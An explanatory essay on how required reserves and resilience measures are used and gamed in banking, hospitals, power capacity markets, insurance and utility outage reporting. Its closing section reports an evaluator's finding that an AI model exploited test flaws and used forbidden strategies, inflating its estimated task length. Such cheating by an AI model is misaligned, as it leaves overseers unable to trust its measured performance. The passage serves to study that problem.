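Banks have the most precisely defined mandate of this kind. After the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee, an international group of bank regulators, introduced the liquidity coverage ratio (LCR):

$$\text{LCR} = \frac{\text{high-quality liquid assets}}{\text{net cash outflows over 30 stressed days}} \ge 100\%$$

Liquid assets are mostly cash and government bonds. The rule sets the share of each kind of deposit that a bank must assume will leave. Imagine a bank with $18 billion of liquid assets and $82 billion of loans, which it funds with $10 billion of its owners' money and these deposits:

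| Deposits | Amount ($ billion) | Share assumed to leave | Outflow ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insured, from households | 50 | 3% | 1.5 |
| Uninsured, from companies | 40 | 40% | 16.0 |
| Total | 90 | | 17.5 |

If the bank expects borrowers to repay $1.5 billion during the month, its net outflow is $16 billion and its LCR is 112.5%. It passes, although its liquid assets would cover less than half of its company deposits.

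### The bank failures of March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) lent to and took deposits from technology companies, and very few of its deposits were insured. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits, and by the next morning they had asked to withdraw another $100 billion. In the example, if only companies ran, and in the same proportion, they would withdraw $34 billion from a bank with $18 billion of liquid assets.

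SVB did not have to meet the LCR because US regulators had exempted banks of its size and type in 2019. The Federal Reserve's review estimated that SVB would have fallen about 9% short of the pre-2019 requirement in December 2022, while some outside analysts calculated from its public accounts that it would have passed. Either way, the rule would have prepared SVB for much smaller withdrawals over a month than it faced in two days.

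Travis Hill, now chair of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), doubts that a larger buffer would have calmed SVB's depositors. According to ABA Banking Journal (2024), he suggested that if the bank had announced it could cover 40% of its deposits, depositors would have rushed to be among the 40%.

Credit Suisse is a better test of the rule's assumptions because the LCR applied to it in full. The bank reported a ratio of about 150% in mid-March, days before the Swiss authorities arranged its sale to UBS. A high ratio can give a bank more time to respond, but it cannot stop customers from leaving once they no longer trust the bank.

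### Hospital beds without staff

Hospital rules are much looser. American hospitals that treat Medicare patients must write an emergency plan, test it and train staff to follow it, but the federal rule does not require a minimum number of spare beds. A federal preparedness program once asked the groups of hospitals it funded to be able to free 20% of their staffed beds within four hours of a disaster.

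The word "staffed" is important. Suppose a hospital has 100 beds, normally treats 80 patients, and needs one nurse on duty for every four. It has 20 spare beds and 20 nurses. A pandemic then sends it 100 patients and makes three nurses ill:

$$\min(100 \text{ beds},\; 17 \text{ nurses} \times 4) = 68 \text{ patients}$$

The hospital can now treat fewer people properly than in a normal week. A rule requiring 20 more beds would not help, because the same infection that fills the beds also keeps staff from working, much as one cold front raises demand for heat and shuts down power plants.

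In March 2020, New York's governor ordered hospitals to add at least 50% more beds, and the state had to appeal for volunteers to staff them. London's Nightingale hospital, built in a conference center with room for up to 4,000 beds, treated 54 patients in the first wave. Its specialist nurses had to come from the hospitals it was meant to relieve, which had expanded their own intensive care. British guidance allowed one specialist nurse, with helpers, to cover up to six patients instead of the usual one. Much of the surge capacity therefore came from staff caring for more patients each, which kept more patients in care but left each with less attention.

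Since the pandemic, some rules have focused on supplies, which inspectors can count. California requires hospitals to hold enough protective equipment for three months of normal use. If an outbreak raised use tenfold, the stock would last about nine days, which may still be long enough to find more.

### The last taxi

A firm may hold the required reserve and still be unwilling to use it. The economist Charles Goodhart illustrated this in 2008 with a story that Saporta (2022), then a senior Bank of England regulator, retold in *Capital and (for a change) Liquidity Buffers*. A traveler reaches a station late at night and finds one taxi, but the driver has to refuse her because a local rule requires a taxi to be waiting there at all times.

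The bank in the example is in the driver's position. Each $1 billion that companies withdraw reduces its liquid assets by $1 billion and its assumed future outflows by $0.4 billion, so its ratio reaches 100% when

$$18 - x = 16 - 0.4x \quad\Rightarrow\quad x \approx 3.3$$

It can pay out only about $3.3 billion of its $18 billion before it reaches the minimum.

The LCR standard allows banks to fall below 100% during stress, and Saporta notes that it sets no automatic penalty and no deadline for rebuilding the reserve. But banks behave as if the limit were firm. The Basel Committee's *Buffer usability and cyclicality in the Basel framework* reports a 2019 survey in which 13 of 23 jurisdictions saw evidence that banks would be reluctant to use their liquid assets in a crisis. Large British banks never fell below 100% between 2016 and 2022, even in the first two years, when the legal minimum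 was lower.

In a 2019 exercise, the Bank of England tested banks against a hypothetical crisis severe enough to make them use their reserves. On average, their ratios fell from 140% to 105%, and most ended above 100%. The banks planned to keep their ratios up partly by cutting loans to households and businesses. If they did this in a real crisis, they would pass the shortage on to their customers.

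Banks have several reasons to hold back. In the 2019 survey, 13 jurisdictions mentioned fear of how supervisors would respond and 18 mentioned fear of the market's reaction. Fear of the market can be reasonable. On 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss and needed new capital, and the run began the next day. Banks also cannot know how long a crisis will last, so some of their caution may be good judgment.

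The evidence that banks were reluctant is stronger than the evidence that their reluctance did harm. The Basel Committee (2022) reported only limited signs that it had affected lending and market activity. Some banks restricted lending in March 2020, but central banks supplied so much money that the pressure soon ended. The average ratio of the largest American banks fell by only 4 percentage points that month. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what would happen in a long crisis without such help.

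A reserve can be useful even when it is not drawn on. The liquidity coverage ratio (LCR) is meant partly to reassure depositors so that they do not run. Grid operators have an even better reason to leave a reserve unused. In a severe shortage, they cut power to some homes while they still have a small reserve, because losing another large plant without one could bring down the whole grid.

### Making required reserves usable

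During the pandemic, regulators mostly encouraged banks to use their liquidity. India's central bank also lowered the minimum ratio to 80% and planned a gradual return to 100%, while Mexico's set a final date for full compliance. British regulators gave no deadline. Saporta concluded that encouragement alone had not overcome banks' reluctance, and some British banks were still unsure how supervisors would treat a ratio below 100%. Lenders repeated that concern in responses the Bank of England published in April 2023, according to Cyprus Mail's *Banks too reluctant to tap cash buffers in a crisis* (2023).

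Saporta distinguished a usable buffer, which a bank may run down while the requirement stays in place, from a releasable one, where the regulator lowers the requirement itself. Regulators can already release one of the capital buffers that banks hold against losses. The Basel Committee found that banks tended to lend more during the pandemic when regulators reduced capital requirements, though the evidence for that buffer was weak. Saporta suggested a releasable buffer for liquidity.

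The regulator would have to know when to release the required slack, and the liquidity coverage ratio (LCR) is a poor guide in a crisis. Suppose a bank has liquid assets of 120 and assumed outflows of 100. It then pays 10 to cover losses on its financial contracts, which leaves liquid assets of 110. The rule bases assumed future payments of this kind on past ones, so assumed outflows also rise to 110. The bank's ratio has dropped from 120% to 100%, although its liquid assets have fallen by only 8%.

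Power grids have a simpler rule than banks for the reserve that covers the sudden loss of a large plant. Under American reliability standards, operators are expected to use this reserve and must restore it within 90 minutes of rebalancing the grid. Nobody treats its use as a sign of failure. Banks could not meet the same deadline, because a lost deposit may not return for months, but a known period for rebuilding would reduce some of their uncertainty about how supervisors would respond.

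### Costs and voluntary reserves

Liquid assets made up 17.2% of major British banks' assets a decade after the financial crisis began, more than double their share in 2007. The Cato Institute's *Easing Liquidity Rules Won't Work If the Fed Keeps Paying Banks* cites a similar rise at large American banks, from roughly 10% before 2008 to about 25%. If the bank in the example earns one percentage point less on liquid assets than on loans, holding $18 billion in liquid assets costs it $180 million a year in lost income.

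The rule did not cause all of that increase. The Federal Reserve pays banks almost 4% interest on the money they keep with it, which has made this slack cheap to hold. The Cato Institute, which favors looser rules, therefore expects banks to keep much of that money there even if regulators relax the LCR.

Critics also worry that firms will drop the reserves they used to hold voluntarily. In the wholesaler's formula, a minimum doesn't change how much a firm holds if it already wanted more. But if a law makes every generator prepare for winter, shortages become rarer, and an owner who had planned to keep extra fuel for shortages has less reason to buy it. Managers may also treat the legal minimum as expert advice on how much is enough.

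British banks aim for liquidity ratios well above the required 100%, and those whose ratios fluctuate more keep higher averages. The extra seems to be a buffer against breaking the rule by accident, much as a newsvendor stocks extra papers in case demand is high. The reserve is real, but a bank that holds it to protect its ratio may be unwilling to use it in a crisis.

### The rules in 2026

American officials now want to loosen the LCR. In a March speech, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of bank supervision, argued that it becomes an "isolated, unusable buffer" in a crisis and leads banks to hoard liquid assets in normal times (Bowman, 2026, *Liquidity Resiliency, Financial Stability, and the Role of the Federal Reserve*). She also called for changes to the discount window, through which the Federal Reserve lends to banks against collateral. Banks avoid it because markets may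 detect the borrowing and take it as a sign of weakness. American Banker's *Fed's Bowman sets her sights on discount window reform* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed the rules for part of this stigma. If banks have to use up their own buffers first, they come to the window only when they are in serious trouble.

According to Orrick (2026), Bessent proposed that the LCR count some of what a bank could borrow against collateral already placed at the discount window, up to a cap. If the cap allowed the example bank to count $3 billion, the bank could meet the minimum with $13 billion of liquid assets instead of $16 billion. A planner trying to lend more would make that cut, so the bank would be safer only if it borrowed when a run began.

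SVB's failure partly supports counting discount window borrowing toward liquidity. Hill told a conference in June that when deposits leave faster than a bank can sell securities, the central bank may be the only practical source of cash, but he also said that the stigma of borrowing from it remains unsolved (Ni, 2026, *FDIC floats counting discount window borrowing toward liquidity*, National Mortgage News). Relying more on the central bank also moves some of the cost of preparing for a run from banks to the public.

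The change seemed close in October, when *Imminent US shake-up of LCR slated to include discount window* (Bautzer, 2026) reported on it. A late-November list of recent regulatory actions in *Bank Regulatory News And Trends* (Hare, Steelman and colleagues, 2026) did not include a proposal on the LCR.

The pandemic showed that hospitals and care homes need spare staff, but the rules still do not ensure that they have it. The United States adopted minimum staffing levels for nursing homes in 2024, but Congress blocked their enforcement until 2034.

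Existing minimums for power and banking apply whether a person or an AI system does the planning, so an AI dispatcher must keep the same grid reserve as a human one. AI-specific rules add little to this. The European Union's AI Act treats AI safety components in electricity, gas, heating, water and road traffic as high-risk. Once the requirements for these components take effect, they must be robust, and the Act mentions backup plans as one way to achieve that. It does not require the grid or water network itself to hold spare capacity. A separate EU law already requires financial firms to maintain redundant computing capacity, which would cover their AI systems too.

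The AI Act also requires trained people to oversee high-risk systems. This is the closest it comes to requiring a staffing reserve, but it sets no minimum number of operators and does not require them to be able to run the network by hand if the software fails.

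## Paying for slack through capacity markets, insurance and contracts

A minimum reserve requirement makes a firm hold slack at its own expense. If a buyer pays for the slack instead, a planner that maximizes profit has a reason to supply it. The buyer still has to decide how much to buy, check that it exists, and hold the seller responsible if the slack isn't available when needed.

### The missing-money problem

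A peaking plant runs only when demand is close to its highest. Ignoring fuel, the Texas backup plant in the earlier example, with fixed costs of $90,000 a year per MW, needs ten hours a year at $9,000 per MWh to break even. If a cap keeps the price lower, the plant falls short by

$$\text{missing money} = F - hP$$

where *F* is the fixed cost, *h* the hours of shortage in a year and *P* the highest price allowed.

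| Price cap ($ per MWh) | Shortage hours a year | Income ($ per MW) | Missing money ($ per MW) | Missing money per day ($ per MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 10 | 90,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 50,000 | 40,000 | 110 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 20,000 | 70,000 | 192 |
| 9,000 | 5 | 45,000 | 45,000 | 123 |

With a cap of $5,000, the owner loses $40,000 a year and will eventually close the plant, even if customers would rather pay for it than lose power. The Cato Institute writes that price caps are generally well below what customers would pay for uninterrupted service, largely for political reasons. The last row shows the effect of rarer shortages. ERCOT's caution since 2021 has made this case more likely.

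A capacity market fills the gap by paying plants to be available. In this example, $110 a day for each MW would keep the plant open under the $5,000 cap.

### How PJM buys capacity

PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States, serves 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. It buys capacity for a delivery year that runs from June to May:

1. PJM forecasts peak demand. As PJM's *2028/2029 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* explains, it multiplies the forecast by a factor that combines the target reserve margin with the average plant's accreditation.
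2. Accreditation is the share of a plant's capacity that PJM counts on when the grid is most likely to run short. The average is now about 78%.
3. Owners offer their accredited capacity at a price. PJM accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough or reaches the highest price it may pay, and every accepted plant in an area gets the same price.
4. Accepted plants must be available throughout the delivery year.
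5. If a plant delivers less than it promised in an emergency, its owner pays a penalty, which goes to plants that delivered more than they promised.

At the July 2026 price of $325 per megawatt per day, a 100 MW plant with average accreditation earns about $9.3 million a year for being available, whether or not an emergency occurs.

### Winter Storm Elliott

Winter Storm Elliott tested these promises in December 2022. At the worst point, about 47,000 MW of PJM's generating capacity, nearly a quarter of the total, was unexpectedly unavailable. Gas plants made up about 70% of the lost capacity. PJM narrowly avoided ordering blackouts, but utilities in Tennessee and the Carolinas had to cut power to some customers.

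In most of PJM, capacity sold for $50 per MW per day that year, or $18,250 per MW for the full year. The penalty was roughly $3,000 for each missing MWh, and the emergency periods lasted about 23 hours in total. A plant that delivered nothing would therefore have owed about $69,000 per MW, nearly four times its yearly capacity income. But if such a storm comes once in twenty years, the penalty averages only about $3,500 per MW a year, which may not pay for much winter protection.

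PJM's formula produced penalties of nearly $1.8 billion. Plant owners challenged them, and in December 2023 the federal regulator FERC approved a settlement that cut the total to about $1.25 billion. Lincoln Power, which owned two gas plants in Illinois, had already filed for bankruptcy after PJM charged it nearly $40 million. Owners preparing for the next storm may therefore expect to negotiate the penalty down, or to lose no more than their stake in the plant.

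### Accreditation and shared failures

Until the auction for 2025/26, PJM accredited conventional plants by how often they broke down on average. Imagine two 100 MW plants that are each out of action 5% of the time. One fails at random. The other fails only in severe cold, which makes up a tenth of the year, and then it fails half the time. The old method would credit each with 95 MW. But if 80% of the hours when the grid runs short are severely cold, the second plant's average output in those hours is only

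$$0.8 \times 50 + 0.2 \times 100 = 60 \text{ MW}$$

PJM's new method accounts for such shared failures. PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026) says this and related rule changes reduced the supply PJM counted by about 2,600 MW, although no plant had closed. PJM thinks using the method earlier would have revealed the coming shortage sooner.

Accreditation can also increase supply without a new plant. In December 2025, PJM raised the rating for demand response, which pays customers to use less power when asked, from 69% to 92%, partly because those customers had become more available. According to PJM (2025), customers offered about as much as before, but the amount PJM bought rose from 5,531 to 7,299 MW.

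### What the latest auctions bought

PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) shows how prices and reserves have changed:

| Delivery year | Price ($ per MW-day) | Target reserve margin | Margin bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | 28.92 | 17.7% | 20.4% |
| 2025/26 | 269.92 | 17.8% | 18.5% |
| 2026/27 | 329.17 | 18.6% | 18.9% |
| 2027/28 | 333.44 | 20.0% | 14.9% |
| 2028/29 | 325.00 | 20.0% | 14.7% |

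The last three auction prices were at a temporary cap. The auction for 2028/29 fell 6,831 MW short of PJM's requirement, and the one before it fell about 6,500 MW short. These were the first shortfalls across all of PJM. They leave less spare capacity to cover plant failures, though they do not make blackouts certain.

Payments rose from $2.2 billion to $16.4 billion over these five auctions while the margin shrank. Scarcity raises the price, so this doesn't show that paying for capacity is useless. Developers also had little time to respond with new plants. PJM says projects able to open by June 2027 had probably applied to connect to the grid between 2015 and 2021. Turbines and large transformers now take three to four years to arrive, but PJM held the latest auction only 23 months before the delivery year. That auction attracted 525 MW of new or expanded generation.

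Removing the cap would have added little capacity in the short run. In PJM's simulation, the price rose to about $555 in most areas and the total bill rose by $13.3 billion, but the auction bought only 77 MW more. That is about $173 million for each extra MW, and almost all of the money would have gone to plants that PJM was already buying from. PJM warns that owners might have made different offers without the cap, and a higher price could also encourage investors to build plants for later years.

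Paying existing plants can still preserve slack if they would otherwise close. About 54,000 MW of generation retired in PJM between 2011 and 2023, mostly replaced by cheaper gas plants. PJM says the region used up its surplus on the assumption that demand would stay flat. Its auctions were buying more capacity than the target, so an old coal plant had little prospect of being paid to stay open. The auctions were designed to pay for reserves, but the forecasts did not include the data centers that would later need them.

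### Data centers and the cost of a wrong forecast

*Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM's independent market monitor attributes $6.3 billion of the July 2026 auction's cost to data centers, along with nearly half of the $63.6 billion total for the last four auctions. Some of those data centers may never be built. PJM plans a special purchase to cover the latest shortfall, but utilities have since lowered their forecasts. *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reports that analysts at the bank Jefferies think the amount needed could fall from 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW. If they are right, most of the shortfall came from forecasts that were too high.

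The monitor and state consumer advocates asked PJM to postpone its December 2026 auction until it removed data centers from the forecast (Howland 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*). PJM's board refused, arguing that buying less capacity would harm reliability (Phillips, *Maryland Wants PJM's December Auction Delayed Over Data Center Costs*). Buying too much capacity could cost customers billions of dollars, but buying too little could leave them without power if the data centers do arrive.

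The special purchase would pay only for new resources. PJM (2026) wants to open bidding on 1 March 2027, offer commitments of up to 15 years and pay an average of at most $555 per MW-day. Even buying the original 6,831 MW would cost at most about $1.4 billion a year, compared with $13.3 billion for lifting the cap on every plant. Each seller would receive its own bid price and face charges if its project opened late. But National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction* notes that projects have until the 2032/33 delivery year to start operating, four years after the shortfall they are meant to fill.

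Special purchases may also weaken the ordinary auction. After the July results, Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy warned of "an intervention doom loop" (Howland (2026), in *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*). Investors could, for example, stop building for the ordinary auction and wait for the next special one.

### Reliability options and energy-only markets

Reliability options combine a capacity payment with a price guarantee. The seller receives a fixed fee. When the market price rises above an agreed strike price, the seller pays the buyer the difference. Ireland, Italy and Colombia have used versions of these options.

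With a strike price of $500 and a market price of $5,000, the seller owes the buyer $4,500 for each MWh. If her plant is running, she earns $5,000 from the market and keeps $500. If it has failed, she earns nothing and still owes $4,500. She is therefore $5,000 better off running than failing, and the buyer is protected from high prices. PJM's sellers keep both their capacity payment and any high energy prices, so customers may pay twice for the same readiness.

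The fee also replaces an uncertain income with a steady one. For the peaking plant with the $5,000 cap, the fee must cover the $40,000 of missing money and the $45,000 a year that the owner expects to repay. However, a low price cap weakens the penalty for failing, and an option can't guarantee that a new plant gets built. In Ireland, developers abandoned several gas plants that had won such contracts, and the state had to arrange temporary generators.

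Supporters of energy-only markets, such as Cramton, think ordinary forward contracts can secure much of this spare capacity, because they already penalize generators that fail to deliver. Buyers and sellers decide how much to trade, without a central forecast or accreditation. The Cato Institute adds that customers have paid too much in capacity markets because operators tend to overestimate future demand. PJM's results for 2020/21 fit that criticism, since it bought a reserve margin of 23.3% against a target of 15.5%.

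The case depends on buyers being willing to sign long contracts, and in Mays and colleagues' account, retailers often are not. A regulator could require retailers to buy some of their expected needs years ahead, as Australia does when it foresees a shortage. This would leave prices to the market, but someone would again have to forecast demand.

### When insurance rewards a buffer

Business-interruption insurance replaces profit that a firm loses when damage stops its work. Suppose a factory has a 2% chance each year of losing its main transformer, and each week without power costs it $0.5 million. A replacement takes 40 weeks, but a spare would cut the stoppage to four. The insurer charges one and a half times the average loss:

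| | Loss if the transformer fails | Average yearly loss | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a spare | $20 million | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| With a spare | $2 million | $40,000 | $60,000 |

If the spare costs $300,000 a year, the insured factory will buy it to save $540,000 in premiums. An uninsured factory would also buy it, because it reduces the average loss by $360,000. But if the insurer can't tell which factories have spares and charges them all the same premium, an insured factory gains nothing by keeping one, so insurance without inspection can lead a firm to give up a buffer it would have held if uninsured.

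In the 1830s, an insurer refused to lower the premium of Zachariah Allen, a Rhode Island mill owner, after he had improved his mill's fire protection. Allen and other mill owners founded a mutual insurer that inspected its members' mills. Its successor, FM, still sends engineers to examine clients' sites.

Even an insurer that inspects carefully rewards only buffers against losses that its policy covers. Most standard policies require physical damage, and American courts mostly rejected claims for pandemic closures on that ground. Cover for a power cut may begin only after a waiting period and may exclude damage to overhead lines. Insurance also normally pays only for the client's own losses, so a drug wholesaler gets no discount for stock that mainly protects hospital patients.

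Losses that strike many clients together are hard to insure. If 1,000 firms each have a 2% chance of losing $1 million, the average total is $20 million a year. When the losses are independent, a year above $40 million is very unlikely. If one event would hit all the firms, the insurer needs access to $1 billion. Keeping the extra $980 million available at a cost of 5% a year adds $49 million to the premiums, which more than triples them. The insurer may exclude the event instead, and then its premiums give firms no reason to prepare for it.

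### Penalties and payments in supply contracts

A contract can make a supplier pay for the buyer's losses, but most contracts limit how much. Suppose a manufacturer sells a $5 million machine to a water company that would lose $10 million if the machine arrived late. The contract caps the late-delivery penalty at 10% of the price, or $0.5 million. The manufacturer could spend $0.2 million to reserve a backup production slot, which would reduce the chance of a delay by 10 percentage points.

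The slot would save the water company $1 million on average, before counting any penalty it receives. The manufacturer declines the slot because it would save only $50,000 in penalties. The penalty would have to exceed $2 million to change that decision. A better planner at the manufacturer would make the same decision, because the contract leaves most of the water company's loss out of the manufacturer's objective.

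Suppliers have good reasons to insist on caps. One large claim could bankrupt a small manufacturer, and it would charge more to take that risk. The water company could instead pay $0.25 million for the backup slot directly, provided it can check that the manufacturer doesn't sell the slot to someone else.

Gas pipeline companies sell readiness in a similar way. A power plant with a firm transport contract pays to reserve space all year, while one with an interruptible contract pays less but loses its place when the pipeline is full. A plant that runs ten hours a year will rarely pay for firm transport unless a capacity payment or a large enough penalty makes it worthwhile. Even firm transport can't deliver gas from frozen wells, so stored oil may be a better buffer.

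Governments use availability contracts for vaccines. In 2023, the European Commission agreed to pay manufacturers up to €160 million a year to keep capacity ready for 325 million doses, or about €0.50 a dose. If the reserved factories work when needed, this costs much less than building new ones after a pandemic begins.

The United States had tried something similar with Emergent BioSolutions, which agreed in 2012 to keep a factory in Baltimore ready for emergencies. Inspectors found quality problems there in 2020. In early 2021, contamination at the factory ruined about 15 million doses' worth of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine, and production stopped for months.

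## How resilience measures are gamed once they become targets

The US government paid Emergent to keep a factory ready, but learned how ready it was only when a pandemic came. Buyers seldom see reserves against rare disasters in use, so they pay according to indicators such as a plant's stated capacity, a certificate or a written plan. A firm can improve these indicators without improving the reserve.

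Suppose the owner of a 100 MW backup plant receives $4 million a year for being available and spends $2 million a year keeping the plant fit for severe cold. Emergencies come on average once in twenty years. If she stops that work but leaves her paperwork unchanged, she saves $2 million a year and has a 60% chance of going ten years without an emergency that exposes her. She may also believe that her paperwork is accurate. In Texas in 2021, most freeze-related failures happened above the temperature at which owners had said their plants could run, and some of those owners may have believed what they said. Many of the plants that the grid operator PJM was paying to be available also failed in Winter Storm Elliott.

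### Paying only for the work that shows

Stronger rewards can make this worse. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modeled a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Take a power company's repair crew that divides its time between fixing everyday faults, which the company counts, and testing flood pumps, which it doesn't. If the strain on the crew depends only on its total hours, the crew maximizes

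$$a\,t_1 - C(t_1 + t_2)$$

where *t*₁ is the time spent on faults, *t*₂ the time spent on pumps, *a* the bonus per hour of counted work and *C* the cost of the strain. Moving an hour from pumps to faults raises the crew's pay by *a* and leaves the strain unchanged. The crew therefore stops testing pumps, however small the bonus. With a fixed wage it has no reason to favor either task and may do both if asked, so a fixed wage can be best even when the company has a good measure of part of the job. A real crew that worries about floods would not give up the pumps for a tiny bonus, but a large one might persuade it.

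Holmstrom and Milgrom apply the same reasoning to equipment. If nobody can measure how worn a machine is, strong rewards for output encourage workers to neglect its upkeep. They suggest dividing the work so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. The power company could pay its fault crews by results and have a separate, salaried team look after the pumps.

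### Four forms of Goodhart's law

This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, which in its popular form holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The law comes from Charles Goodhart, who also told the story of the last taxi. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the problem can arise.

A grid operator that pays bonuses to the plants with the best winter records will reward luck as well as quality. If luck varies as much as quality, a plant that scores ten points above average is, on average, only five points above average in quality. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, which is closely related to the optimizer's curse and affects every inexact measure.

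In the extremal form, a measure works in ordinary conditions and fails outside them. During an evening peak, a megawatt of batteries can protect a grid about as well as a megawatt of gas plant. A planner told to buy as many megawatts of reserve as its budget allows might buy almost nothing but batteries, which a four-day freeze would drain on the first night.

The causal form arises when someone changes a measure without changing the factor that drove both the measure and the outcome. Suppose water companies with long emergency plans recover faster from floods, because companies with many engineers write longer plans and also make faster repairs. If a regulator requires every company to write a 200-page plan, the companies will comply with the same number of engineers, and repairs will be no faster.

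Finally, in the adversarial form, someone who knows the measure manipulates it to serve other aims. For example, a plant owner who knows the date of the annual test can hire extra mechanics for that week only.

### Outage figures that leave out the storms

Electricity regulators often judge network companies by two averages, the system average interruption duration index (SAIDI) and the system average interruption frequency index (SAIFI):

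$$\text{SAIDI} = \frac{\text{customer-minutes without power}}{\text{customers served}} \qquad \text{SAIFI} = \frac{\text{customer interruptions}}{\text{customers served}}$$

Companies often report both without "major event days". Under a widely used standard from the engineering association IEEE, which Berkeley Lab (2018) summarizes, a company takes up to five years of daily SAIDI figures, drops the days without outages and converts the rest to logarithms. With α as their mean and β as their standard deviation, a major event day is one on which SAIDI exceeds

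$$T = e^{\alpha + 2.5\beta}$$

If the logarithms follow a normal distribution, this removes about 0.6% of days, or 2.3 a year.

A hypothetical utility has a median day of 0.2 minutes of outage per customer and a β of 1.2, which puts its threshold at about 4 minutes. A hurricane that leaves a fifth of its customers without power for three days adds 864 minutes, all of which the utility excludes from the index. The same money could pay either for tree trimming, which would save 6 minutes a year on ordinary days, or for flood walls, which would halve the damage from a hurricane that comes once in ten years.

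| Spending | Minutes saved per customer, yearly average | Improvement in the reported index |
|---|---|---|
| Trimming trees | 6 | 6 |
| Flood walls | 43 | 0 |

A utility judged only on the reported index gains nothing from the flood walls. Protection can even hurt its score. If stronger poles reduce outage time on a stormy day from 5 minutes to 3.5, the day falls below the threshold for exclusion and adds 3.5 minutes to the reported total.

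Leaving storms out makes sense because extreme events can skew the figures and hide a company's typical performance (Canadian Electricity Association, 2015). The IEEE describes a major event as one that exceeds the reasonable design or operating limits of the system. But the statistical rule is based only on how many minutes of service customers lost, so a storm that a well-built grid would have survived can count as a major event because the utility's own grid failed.

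The excluded outages account for a large part of the time customers spend without power. In Berkeley Lab's figures for 2015, customers of investor-owned American utilities were without power for an average of 237 minutes counting major events and 136 minutes excluding them. For municipal utilities, the figures were 115 and 50. Among the investor-owned utilities, major events added about 0.2 interruptions per customer, so those interruptions were few but long.

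After Hurricane Fiona, Puerto Rico's reliability figures for the 2023 financial year left out 37 days. *Motion in Compliance* (2025), a filing to the island's energy regulator, argues that comparing these figures with the following year's does not necessarily show a decline in reliability. The rule for excluding major event days assumes that daily outages follow a particular distribution, an assumption Billinton and Acharya had already criticized in *Major event day segmentation* (2006). But finding a better rule is difficult. *Evaluating the Performance of the IEEE Standard 1366 Method* tested several alternatives on data from many utilities, and each made the yearly figures steadier for some companies and less steady for others.

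The choice of rule can affect a company's income. According to its *Major Event Day Threshold calculation*, the Australian Energy Regulator includes the same threshold in its incentive scheme for network companies but lets a company propose a different method.

### Banks on the last day of the quarter

Banks can change their reported buffers, such as the leverage ratio, within days. The leverage ratio is a bank's own capital divided by its total exposures. In a repo, a bank borrows cash by selling a security and agreeing to buy it back, often the next day, and the cash adds to its exposures. A bank with capital of 45 and exposures of 1,000 has a ratio of 4.5%. If it lets repos worth 100 lapse on the last day of a 90-day quarter, its exposures fall to 900 and it reports 5.0%. If it had to use its average exposures over the quarter, the same step would raise the ratio by less than 0.01 percentage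 points.

European banks began disclosing their leverage ratios in early 2015. BloombergQuint's *European Banks Exploit a Weakness to Cut $145 Billion in Trades* cites Bank for International Settlements figures showing that large euro-area banks cut their borrowing from American money-market funds by $35 billion at the end of 2015 and by $145 billion at the end of 2017.

*Window dressing of regulatory metrics*, by Bassi, Behn and colleagues, tracks 36 large euro-area banks daily from 2016 to 2021. The banks reduced the repos on their balance sheets by about 12.5%, or €66 billion, before the end of a quarter, and by up to 25%, or €132 billion, before the end of a year. They started cutting two-week repos ten or eleven trading days before the reporting date, but overnight repos only in the last two days. A general fall in demand for repos would not explain that timing. Banks with low leverage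 ratios cut the most. Differences in the liquidity coverage ratio had no such effect, so the study gives no sign that banks were also window dressing that ratio.

The best evidence that averaging makes a measure harder to game comes from *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets* (Munyan, 2015). Banks from outside the United States removed about $170 billion, roughly a tenth of the total, from one American repo market before each quarter-end. American banks, which had to report quarterly averages as well as quarter-end figures, showed no comparable drop. Both groups traded in the same market, so a difference in skill is unlikely to explain the gap. Other rules also differed between their home countries, but Munyan considers the reporting difference the main cause. The result supports the view that changing the objective changes how large a buffer firms hold between inspections.

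Averaging one measure still leaves others open to gaming. *Persistency of window dressing practices in the U.S. repo markets* (2022) found that strict application of the new bank rules removed banks' motive to improve their leverage ratios at quarter-end. Some American banks still shrank their repos because this lowered their deposit insurance premiums.

Extra capital requirements for the world's most important banks create a similar motive at year-end. Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework*, estimate that these rules cause about half of the year-end fall in privately traded derivatives, or 3% to 5% of global activity. The Full FX's *Basel Committee Seeks to Clamp Down on G-SIB “Window Dressing”* reports that the Basel Committee has consulted on replacing year-end figures with averages, preferably daily ones. *Basel war on window-dressing may smooth liquidity,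 at a price* warns that this could also reduce how much business banks can take on. Some of that reduction would be intended, since banks would have to hold the reported buffer all year.

### What stronger optimizers add

Bankers found these gaps without AI. Manheim and Garrabrant expect the harm to grow as more effort goes into optimizing a measure. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* still described its AI models as too weak to deliberately manipulate the measure they were optimizing, and warned that its results might not hold for models that could do so.

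METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems, tried to estimate the length of the software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time, measured by how long they take a human. The model exploited flaws in the tests or used forbidden strategies often enough to spoil the estimate. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate (hours) |
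|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 |
| Count it as success | More than 270 |

METR considers none of these figures robust and notes that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post, though METR writes that the review did not change its conclusions. If the first figure is close to correct, a regulator who scored this system without checking for cheating would have overestimated it more than twentyfold.

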